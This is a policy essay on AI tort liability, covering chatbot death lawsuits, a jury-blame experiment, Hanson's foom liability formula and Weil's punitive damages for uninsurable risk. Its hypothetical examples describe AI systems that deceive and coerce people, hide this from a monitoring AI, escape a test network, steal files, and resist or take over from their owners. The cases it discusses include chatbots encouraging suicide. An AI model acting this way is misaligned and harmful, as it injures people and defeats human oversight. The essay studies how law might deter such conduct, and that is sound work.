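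These rulings don't yet amount to a rule. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the allegations are true, so nobody tested whether the app was defective or had caused the death. A trial judge's opinion may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them. An appeal could have produced a binding answer, but the parties settled first. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not available. The question Judge Conway had answered in 2025 was still open in October 2026, when OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, as Field reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

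Character.AI may not be able to pay many more claims. It entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, so anyone with a new claim would have to wait with its other creditors.

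Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, but the case has produced no rule about a developer's duties. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the case with other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge. On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

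Grouping the cases may improve the eventual rule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026) gives some details of eight of the twelve. Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A judge who sees all of them can consider whether a safeguard that a teenager needs is also reasonable for a man of 48, which is harder with only one case. But a single judge's mistake could affect every case in the group.

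These cases only partly support Rubin's worry about one-sided litigation. The families may never sue again, but their lawyers will bring more cases, so they have a reason to want useful precedents. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five of the Character.AI cases that Duffy described, and it has also filed suits against OpenAI. But each client is entitled to prefer a private settlement to a precedent that would help strangers, and all the parties in *Garcia* settled.

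The companies changed their products without waiting for a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Supporters of liability can fairly count these as results, since the fear of paying damages is supposed to influence companies before a court orders anything. But both companies were also facing terrible publicity, and Garcia had testified before Congress, so nobody can say how much they would have changed if lawsuits had been impossible.

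### Slow cases and fast models

Judge Conway's ruling came fifteen months after Sewell Setzer's death. Nearly twenty months after Adam Raine's death, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable for it. OpenAI released GPT-5 nineteen days before Raine's parents sued, then several smaller updates, and then GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The coordinated cases concern an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The court had grouped the cases ten days earlier. Any verdict will therefore concern a model that consumers can no longer choose in the app.

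The wait could be much longer, judging by similar claims against social media companies. In one large California proceeding, jury selection for the first trial began in January 2026, although some of the cases dated from 2021 (Batt, 2026, *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity*). Courts in California and New Mexico returned verdicts against social media companies that March.

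Fathom, an organisation that wants government-licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, thinks such delays make lawsuits a bad source of safety standards. A juror with no technical training might have to decide whether a company chose the right tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorganised. By the time of the verdict, AI would have changed so much that other companies would probably learn nothing about what reasonable care now required. Fathom accepts that juries handle ordinary questions well, such as whether somebody was driving too fast.

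Dean Ball, a Fathom fellow, makes a related complaint in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He points out that judges, juries and scholars built most of America's strict product liability without any legislature voting on it. If they did the same for AI, developers could escape strict liability only by persuading lawmakers to pass a statute. He also compares tort cases to a casino, in which a few lucky people win large settlements. On this view, a developer learns little from a verdict because another jury might have decided a similar case the other way.

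Some rules survive changes in technology. In 1928, two tugboats lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had carried storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners responsible even though most tugs had no radio at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Tug owners could still use the ruling even though it came four years after the storm.

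A court could make an equally durable rule out of *Raine*. "Do not let a chatbot encourage a suicidal child" would apply to GPT-6 as well as to GPT-4o, and jurors need no training to understand it. Fathom's objection is much stronger when the complaint is that a developer should have used a different test for hidden dangerous abilities. The best test may change every few months, and jurors would have to rely on experts who disagree. Choices of this kind matter most for the largest risks.

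### How mock jurors blamed an AI system

Another problem is that jurors may blame the AI itself. An AI system cannot pay damages or be a defendant, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) ran an experiment to test how people would assign blame.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages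 would affect the damages, and an on-screen calculator showed them the amounts.

In the first stage, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the share.

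The shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim suffers a $100,000 loss, and a juror assigns 10% of the fault to her, 20% to the user, 40% to the deployer and 30% to the AI. Many states reduce a victim's damages by her share of the fault. If the juror moves the AI's whole share to the deployer, the victim is entitled to $90,000. If the juror instead moves 20 of the AI's 30 points to her, she is entitled to $70,000. A few states bar a victim's claim if she has any fault at all, so a juror there who moved even one point to a blameless victim would leave her with nothing.

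The last stage was more encouraging about juries. Some of the rules have a sharp threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least half to blame. Few participants moved their percentages across a threshold after learning about it, although jurors who disliked the result might be expected to do so. Those who did gave new arguments about the facts and did not mention the rule or the money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all the damages they are owed from anyone who carelessly deployed or used generative AI, so that misplaced blame would do less harm.

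The participants read short descriptions without hearing from lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. The first stage also let them blame the AI itself, which a real verdict form would not. More importantly, the experiment did not ask anyone to judge whether a company had chosen adequate safety tests. The results give a reason to worry that deployers may pay too little, but they do not test Fathom's objection.

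### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking for danger

Courts can learn only from what the parties show them, and most of what anyone knows about the risks of frontier AI comes from the developers. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason to learn less and publish less. If a company tests a model and finds a new danger, the results can later help a victim prove that the company foresaw the harm and could have prevented it, whereas a company that never ran the test can say that nobody knew. He thinks the threat of a lawsuit may actively suppress the information the public most needs, and that better liability rules would not be enough to solve the problem.

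A recent suit against OpenAI shows how publishing rules for a model's behavior can help plaintiffs. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. Their complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK, users cannot override the document's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice. They have not proved their case, but this argument would have been harder to make if OpenAI had kept the document private.

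Strict liability should make developers more willing to look for flaws in their models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $20 million. Testing, and repairing the model if necessary, costs $3 million on average and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer runs the test, because otherwise it expects to pay $5 million in damages. Under negligence it pays nothing if a court accepts that the flaw was unforeseeable, so it may prefer not to run the test.

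Negligence law addresses this because a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. In the example, the developer will run the test if it thinks a court is more than 60% likely to call the failure to test careless. That likelihood is plausible for a familiar danger that other companies already test for, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. It is much less plausible for dangers that nobody has looked for before, which are the ones that worry Ramakrishnan most.

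An AI developer that found a flaw and released the model anyway could face punitive damages under either negligence or strict liability. In 1972, a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision, and lawyers for a badly burned passenger used Ford's own crash tests to show that the company had known the fuel tank was weak. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

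Strict liability may also make developers less willing to publish what they find. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness. They mainly have to prove that the model caused the injury, and a published test report might do that, so a developer would have good reason to repair the flaw quietly. Under negligence, publishing thorough tests at least helps to show that the developer was careful. Strict liability therefore probably strengthens the incentive to investigate but weakens the incentive to disclose. Other developers may have the same flaw, and they cannot repair it if they never hear about it.

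Supporters of liability can reply that lawsuits also reveal companies' secrets. Once a case begins, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and courts punish companies that destroy them. When Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994, it obtained tens of millions of pages, many of which are now public. But by then, tobacco researchers had known about the dangers for decades. A lawsuit also cannot reveal results from tests that nobody ran, and a company that expects to hand over its files may tell its staff to write less down. If the case settles early, as *Garcia* did, the public may see very little.

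A law could instead require developers to report what they find, whether or not anyone sues. California already requires large frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. This makes it harder to hide a known incident, but it gives companies no reason to look for incidents, because the deadline starts only on discovery. Fear of lawsuits could also make the reports vague. American aviation law addresses that problem by barring federal crash investigators' final reports as evidence in damages suits. A similar rule for AI would make it safer for companies to be frank. Victims could still gather the underlying facts themselves, though they would need experts and money.

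Whistleblower protection helps when managers know about a danger and keep quiet. If an engineer can report the danger without being fired, the company has less reason to hide it, because it is more likely to come out anyway. The protection is less useful if the managers have decided not to investigate. The engineer could then report that the company had skipped a test, which might be enough to alert a regulator, but could not say what the test would have found.

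## Robin Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI is about to kill everyone, but he doesn't want policy to depend on his or anyone else's estimate of the risk. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he looks for a rule that would help a lot if the danger is large and do little harm if it is small. He suggests making AI companies pay far more than the harm they caused when an accident resembles the start of a catastrophe.

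Hanson has in mind a hypothetical catastrophe called foom, in which one AI system's abilities grow very fast and it escapes its owners' control. In this scenario, a company gives an AI system the task of improving itself. The system finds a method far better than any known before, which nobody else has and which works for a very wide range of tasks. As its abilities grow, the system becomes an agent and its goals change radically. Its owners notice nothing alarming, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist their control, and it then kills everyone.

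A foom catastrophe requires so many steps that Hanson expects many accidents in which only some of them happen. An AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape from its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. Companies and courts would survive these near misses. If companies had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would work to prevent them, which Hanson expects would also make the full catastrophe less likely. People who fear foom may doubt that near misses would come first, since a clever enough AI system might wait until it was sure of succeeding.

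Hanson would combine strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance. He favours strict liability because nobody can say how much care is enough to prevent foom. The extra damages would make up for harms that never lead to a penalty, including the catastrophe itself. The insurance requirement would make companies prove in advance that they could pay.

### How the formula works

Hanson proposes this formula for the damages:

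D = (M + H) × F^N

The court sets the total the company owes at *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm the victims suffered, *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of conditions, out of eight taken from the foom story, that contributed to the harm.

Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm, *M* is $5 million and *F* is 2. If six of the eight conditions contributed, the sum of $15 million doubles six times, and the company owes $960 million. If *F* is 3 and all eight conditions contributed, it owes about $98 billion. The table shows the damages for the same accident with other values.

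| Conditions that contributed | F = 1.5 | F = 2 | F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $34 million | $60 million | $135 million |
| 4 | $76 million | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| 6 | $171 million | $960 million | $10.9 billion |
| 8 | $384 million | $3.8 billion | $98.4 billion |

Damages on this scale can make it worthwhile for a company to take precautions that ordinary damages would not. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of the accident that meets six conditions, and a monitoring system costing $8 million a year would halve that chance. With ordinary damages of $10 million, the system would save the company only $100,000 a year on average, so the company wouldn't buy it. With *F* at 2, the system would save $9.6 million a year on average, and the company would buy it. The same monitoring might also catch an AI system that would otherwise have killed everyone.

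The damages depend much more on *F* than on *M*. With all eight conditions, raising *F* from 2 to 2.2 more than doubles them, from $3.8 billion to $8.2 billion. Doubling *M* from $5 million to $10 million raises them by only a third.

### Counting the conditions

The formula looks mechanical, but someone has to decide what *N* is. Consider the escaped hacking agent that cost the warehouse company $5 million.

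| Condition | Did it contribute to the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Self-improving | No |
| Agentic | Yes |
| Wide scope of tasks | Disputed: the developer was testing its hacking, but it also operated the cooling controls |
| Intentional deception | No |
| Negligent monitoring by the owner | Disputed: the developer says that someone was watching the alarm |
| Values changing greatly | No |
| Fighting its owners for self-control | Disputed: it left the test network, but nobody had tried to stop it |
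| Stealing property that its owner does not own | Yes: it copied the company's files |

With *M* at $5 million and *F* at 2, the developer owes $40 million if the court counts two conditions and $320 million if it counts five. With *F* at 3, the range is $90 million to $2.4 billion, even though both sides agree about what happened and what it cost. One disputed condition is whether the developer was negligent, which strict liability was supposed to make irrelevant.

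Weil discussed the proposal with Filan (2024) in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He recalled that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil thought it would do so only a little. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil didn't see how a court would treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". A court could count half a condition, which at *F* = 2 would multiply the damages by about 1.4 instead of 2, but the two sides would then argue about the fraction.

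They might also argue about how many accidents there were. When *F* is 2, a company owes $960 million for a single accident that causes $10 million of harm and meets six conditions. If the company persuades the court that there were two accidents, each causing $5 million of harm and meeting three of the conditions, it owes $160 million in total.

Hanson doesn't explain why the conditions should have equal weight, or why each should multiply the damages instead of adding to them. One set of assumptions would justify both choices. If foom needs all eight conditions, and each missing one independently had a 1/*F* chance of being present too, then an accident with *N* conditions had a (1/*F*)^(8−*N*) chance of becoming a catastrophe. With *F* at 2, that is one in four when two conditions are missing and one in eight when three are. Each further condition would then multiply the chance of catastrophe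 by *F*, as it does the damages.

But the conditions are not equally rare. Today's chatbots already handle a wide range of tasks, while an AI system whose values had changed greatly would be alarming even if it met none of the other conditions. The formula gives the same score to a versatile agent that steals a file and to a system that deceives its owners, develops new values and fights for control. The conditions are also not independent, since a system fighting its owners will probably deceive them too. Weil also finds equal weights unpersuasive, and proposes that juries instead estimate how much uninsurable harm the company risked.

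### Small accidents and a $20 million phone

*M* matters most when little harm occurs. Suppose engineers stop an AI system after it has met six conditions but done only $100,000 of harm. At *F* = 2, the company would owe $6.4 million under a formula without *M*, and $326 million with *M* at $5 million. The larger sum seems right for a near miss, because how dangerous the system was has little to do with how much harm it did. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) calls the known data losses from OpenAI's July 2026 breaches fairly benign, so damages based on harm alone might have been small.

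However, *M* also applies to accidents that have nothing to do with foom. An AI agent asked to tidy someone's files might wipe a $500 phone by mistake. If its agency and its wide scope of tasks both contributed to the mistake, its developer would owe just over $20 million. Agents will make mistakes like this whether or not foom is possible, which seriously undermines Hanson's claim that the policy would cost little if the risk is low. He has said that lawsuits will be rare if near misses are rare, but an accident needs to meet only one of the eight conditions to qualify.

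Filan argues for this general approach in a draft, *Why I like AI doom liability*, and suggests allowing such suits only after large enough disasters, to discourage frivolous ones. That would exclude the phone case, but also the narrow escapes with little harm that *M* is meant to punish. Requiring a minimum number of conditions, perhaps four, would separate the two better.

### Who sets the numbers and who gets the money

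Hanson doesn't set values for *M* and *F*. He says that if people could agree on this kind of policy, they could then just argue about the values. Weil told Filan that judges were unlikely to make juries follow someone's formula, but that a legislature could write one into a statute. Even then, the US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages, and the $960 million award includes $95 of extra damages for every dollar of harm.

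A legislator who thinks foom is a fantasy will want *F* barely above 1, and one who expects it may want 3 or more. For the $10 million accident with all eight conditions, an *F* of 1.1 gives $32 million and an *F* of 3 gives $98 billion. When legislators choose *F*, they therefore face the disagreement about risk that Hanson hoped to avoid. Juries do avoid it, because they have to decide whether an AI system deceived its owners, which is hard, but not how likely it was to end the human race.

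In June 2024 Hanson added a note that victims should get not much more than *D*, with the rest going to "a much more diffuse recipient". Since *D* is the whole award, he probably meant *H*. A victim who lost $10 million would then receive about that much, and the other $950 million might go to the public. Georgia already does something similar by taking 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases, after legal costs.

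This avoids giving a fortune to whoever happens to be harmed in an AI accident, but it weakens the victim's reason to prove the conditions. She would receive about $10 million however many conditions were met, so she would have no reason to pay experts to show that the system deceived its owners. The company could also offer her $50 million to settle, which would leave her much better off, save the company $910 million, and give the public nothing. A government that wanted its share would need a say in the settlement or its own lawyers in the case.

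### Near misses that hurt nobody

Some readers objected that liability covers harm, not risk, so nobody would have a claim if an AI system tried to take over the world and failed without injuring anyone. Hanson replied that he used "near miss" to mean an event in which one party hurts another whom it had a duty not to hurt, an AI system plays a part, and at least one of the eight conditions is present. The proposal therefore increases the damages for actual injuries without creating liability for harmless escapes.

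Peter McCluskey of the blog Bayesian Investor describes a case that Hanson's proposal might not cover in a 2023 post also called *Foom Liability*. An AI system hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, and someone shuts it down before it clearly harms any innocent person. McCluskey guesses that the right penalty is about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson's formula would produce that figure with all eight conditions met, *M* at $5 million and *F* at about 2.6, but only if the system had hurt somebody. A court could therefore award $10 billion if it found $1,000 of damage, but nothing if it found none.

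One advantage of requiring harm is that a company that catches its AI system trying to escape before anyone is hurt can say so publicly without owing damages. Once somebody is hurt, the company has a strong reason to keep quiet, because with *F* at 3, hiding two conditions would divide the damages by nine. But it cannot choose in advance which accidents will come to light, so the threat of a huge award still gives it a reason to prevent them all.

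### Support from people more worried than Hanson

Hanson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, as saying that if countries enforced the rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, but without it a developer could move to a country that lacks the rule. Filan points out in the draft that the rule would also do little about AI systems that governments build, and might make government development cheaper relative to private development.

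McCluskey first thought foom liability would amount to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. He later thought it would be modestly better than any ban or pause governments were likely to adopt. His version would require the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Weil told Filan in 2024 that existing policies tended to cover no more than about $10 billion.

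McCluskey guesses that liability would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for human extinction. This bothers him less than it might, because he doesn't expect a company like Google DeepMind to train a system that it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worries more about an overconfident company whose system he thinks has a 5% chance of killing everyone, while its insurer thinks it has a 5% chance of starting a minor war. The prospect of paying for the war may be enough to make the company and its insurer take precautions, even if neither believes the system could cause extinction.

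He also estimated how the policy would turn out if countries did agree to impose strict liability for accidents of this kind.

| Outcome | McCluskey's estimate | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ban | 55% | AI companies postpone risky training, but some start-ups find ways around the requirement |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies pursue AGI whatever the insurance costs |
| Useful delay | 10% | AGI arrives a year or two later, after more safety research |
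| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can buy cover, and insurers teach them little about safety |
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell cover, and the authorities suppress uninsured research |

The leaky ban is the most likely outcome because it is hard to write a rule that separates software that might foom from software that won't. McCluskey compares the problem to the laws on taxis and hotels, which Uber and Airbnb got around by not quite meeting the definitions. He thinks a leaky ban might give safety researchers one to five more years, but would also make a reckless developer more likely to build AGI first. He gives foom insurance a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, and thinks the danger is great enough to make it well worth pursuing.

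## Weil's punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

When injurers often escape being sued, the usual remedy is to charge them the harm divided by *q*, the fraction of cases in which they pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) made this a general principle in *Punitive Damages*, arguing that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under this principle, the amount does not depend on how badly the injurer behaved or how rich it is, although American courts consider both. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, adds that the best figure is lower than the harm divided by *q* under some ways of setting penalties and can be higher under others.

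For human extinction, *q* is zero because no court would be left to collect damages, and no multiplier can make up for that. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes to "pull forward" the liability. If a developer's system caused a smaller harm that revealed the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked, even if it had not been malicious or reckless. This charges for an injury that has not happened, which goes further than Polinsky and Shavell, whose multiplier makes up for actual injuries to people who never sued.

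Weil's paper is due to appear in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The formula discussed here comes from the 2024 draft, but he has kept the basic proposal, which Harvard College (2026) listed as a topic for a February talk.

### A clinical trial and a formula

In Weil's main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some participants, and hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The outcome could have been worse. Perhaps the system cared only about finishing this one trial, or did not understand its situation well enough to wait for a better opportunity. But when the company deployed the system, it could not have been confident that the harm would be this limited.

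Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil gives the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one victim are

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

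*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, $2 billion in the example. (Hanson's *N* is a different variable, the number of conditions.) *CP* is the victim's compensatory damages, and *CT* is all the practically compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. *EP* and *EA* are elasticities, which measure how far precautions against one kind of harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a precaution that halves the victim's kind of injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

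The elasticities make punitive damages larger for the injuries that reveal the most about the uninsurable risk. Suppose the trial system also made billing errors that cost another hundred people $100,000 each. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against billing errors 0.25, so the average is 0.625. Each deceived participant then receives $16 million in punitive damages, and each victim of a billing error receives $4 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now saves more by preventing deception than by preventing billing errors.

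Weil is inconsistent about *CT*. He defines it as expected harm, but his explanation of how a court would estimate it uses the harm the system actually did. Suppose the company had a one in ten chance of causing the trial injuries and would otherwise have caused no compensable harm. The expected harm was then $1 million, not $10 million, and the formula gives each participant $200 million. This is correct under the multiplier, because a company that pays $20 billion one time in ten pays $2 billion on average. If the court used the $10 million of actual harm, each participant would receive $20 million, and the company would pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

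### When the award is larger than the company

The same arithmetic soon produces awards no developer could pay. The figures here are simplified and do not describe any real system. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, as Filan mentioned in his interview with Weil. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If the system has a 10% chance of causing a compensable case that reveals the risk, the award in that case has to be $800 billion.

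Suppose a court could collect $100 billion from the developer and its insurers. This is a generous assumption, since $100 billion is the top of the range McCluskey would require in *Foom Liability*. The table shows how much of each risk the developer would pay for.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Award needed | Share of the risk charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $8 billion | All |
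| 1 in 8 million | $10 billion | $100 billion | All |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion | 1.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion | 0.0125% |

The method charges developers in full only for risks of up to about one in eight million. That limit would rise to one in 800,000 if a revealing case were certain to occur, or if the developer were ten times as wealthy. Filan told Weil that many people put the chance of doom from AI development as a whole above 10%. If one model accounted for a ten-thousandth of that, its risk would be one in 100,000, and its developer would pay for about an eightieth of it. Weil accepted that a system with a very high chance of causing a catastrophe would produce an award too big to collect, and said that his method was meant for chances such as one in a hundred, a thousand or a million.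 On these assumptions, though, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is too high to be charged in full.

A partial charge would still be a large change from today. Suppose the revealing case for the one-in-a-million system does $10 million of harm. With compensatory damages alone, a 10% chance of that case costs the developer $1 million on average. With punitive damages up to the $100 billion limit, it costs about $10 billion. If waiting six months for better safety tools cost $3 billion and halved the chance of the revealing case, it would reduce the developer's expected damages by $5 billion.

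But the charge would be too small to stop some bad bets. Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, while the expected loss to everyone is $80 billion. The company should not go ahead unless the product is worth at least $30 billion more to the public than the company earns from it, but an expected bill of $10 billion would not deter it.

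The limit on what a developer can pay also changes which precautions save it money. Suppose the developer halves the chance of extinction without affecting the smaller accidents. The award should fall from $800 billion to $400 billion, but the developer would pay $100 billion either way, so it saves nothing. Now suppose it halves the chance of the smaller accidents and leaves the chance of extinction alone. Under Weil's formula, the award should double to keep the expected bill the same, because courts now have half as many chances to charge for the same extinction risk. But the developer is already paying all it has, so its expected bill falls by half. Once the award exceeds what the developer can pay, punitive damages therefore reward it only for preventing near misses, which helps against extinction only if the same precautions prevent both.

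### Hanson's checklist and Weil's estimate

Hanson would calculate the damages for the clinical trial differently. Suppose a court counted four of his conditions: the system was an agent, it had a wide scope of tasks, it deceived people, and its owner monitored it negligently. With his fixed sum at $5 million, the company would owe $240 million in total if the multiplier was 2 and $1.2 billion if it was 3. These totals would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.002% or 20%. Weil's total punitive damages, with actual harm as *CT*, would be $20 million at the lower chance and $200 billion at the higher one.

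Weil accepts that his variables would be hard to estimate, but he prefers them because they measure the harm the developer risked, while Hanson's conditions are only loosely related to that harm. The drawback is that a jury may have to choose between estimates of 0.002% and 20%, a ten-thousandfold difference in the award.

Weil's formula works better than Hanson's rule for the agent that wipes a $500 phone by mistake, which could cost its developer over $20 million under Hanson's rule. Suppose the agent's expected uninsurable harm is $2 billion and its expected compensable harm is $10 million. If precautions against such mistakes reduce the risk of catastrophe a hundredth as much as the average precaution, the phone's owner gets $1,000 in punitive damages. This result depends on comparing the $500 loss with all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. If the court counted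 only actual harm, and the phone was the only thing the agent had damaged so far, the owner would get the whole $2 billion.

As a compromise, Filan suggested that researchers spend a year looking for a simple checklist that gave roughly the same results as Weil's formula. Developers could then predict what they would owe, and juries would have less to argue about. Weil thought such a checklist would be very valuable, but that nobody yet knew enough to write one. This may be the best use for Hanson's idea, since the research would provide some evidence for the weights on his conditions.

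### Malice, ratios and the insurance ban

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil describes recklessness as conduct so unreasonable that even a normally careless person would have avoided it. The company in the clinical trial presumably believed its system was safe, so it would probably owe no punitive damages under current law.

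Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for this requirement, because a company that escapes liability by luck needs the same correction as one that escapes on purpose. Weil agrees, but he doesn't expect judges to be persuaded. He told Filan that judges did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are "much more prestigious people than I am". Many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, and a company that took reasonable care does not deserve it. Polinsky and Shavell partly answer this by pointing out that shareholders and customers often bear the cost of an award against a corporation, while the guilty employees escape. If the award mostly misses the people who deserve punishment, deterrence is the better reason for having it.

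A legislature could abolish the requirement for AI cases alone. Weil still wants victims' lawyers to make the argument in court, because it would help if even one state's courts agreed, and a refusal would show legislators that they need to act.

The US Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a state legislature cannot change it. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama man had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. The state's courts awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award was so excessive that it violated due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages and $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial award has a ratio of 200 to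 one. At ten to one, the participants could collect a total of $100 million in punitive damages, or 5% of the $2 billion risk. A near miss that did only $1,000 of harm could lead to $10,000 in punitive damages, however dangerous the system was.

Courts have allowed exceptions. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 each for two motel guests who had been awarded $5,000 each in compensation for bedbug bites. A 1993 case is more useful to Weil. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the fraud could have cost the victim millions if it had succeeded. If a court compared Weil's $2 billion with the $1 trillion that the catastrophe would have cost, the award would look modest. But the 1993 case involved a deliberate fraud aimed at the company that won the damages.

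In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill is outside the case. If each life is valued at $10 million, one plaintiff's share of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10.

Weil thinks a statute might solve much of the constitutional problem. Part of the Supreme Court's concern is that defendants should have fair notice of how severe a penalty could be, and a statute that set out the formula would give developers that notice before they trained anything. This is a reasonable answer to *Gore*, in which BMW could hardly have foreseen a $2 million penalty for failing to disclose that a car had been repainted. It is a much less convincing answer to *Philip Morris*, because even with notice, the developer would still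 be paying for the risk to people outside the lawsuit.

State insurance law is another difficulty. California and New York, among other states, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Delaware does allow it. Where the ban applies, victims can collect punitive damages only from the developer's own assets, and the developer's insurer has little reason to care about catastrophes. If the clinical trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, cover for the compensatory damages would cost about $1 million, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Covering the $2 billion punitive award too would add about $200 million. Only the larger premium would make the developer reconsider the trial.

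This matters to Weil because he relies on insurers to restrain developers who don't believe their systems are dangerous. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect that insurers may have to cover liability for near misses, which would require some states to lift the ban. The case for lifting it is good, because Weil's award is meant to put a price on taking a risk, and that price still affects the developer when it is paid as an insurance premium.

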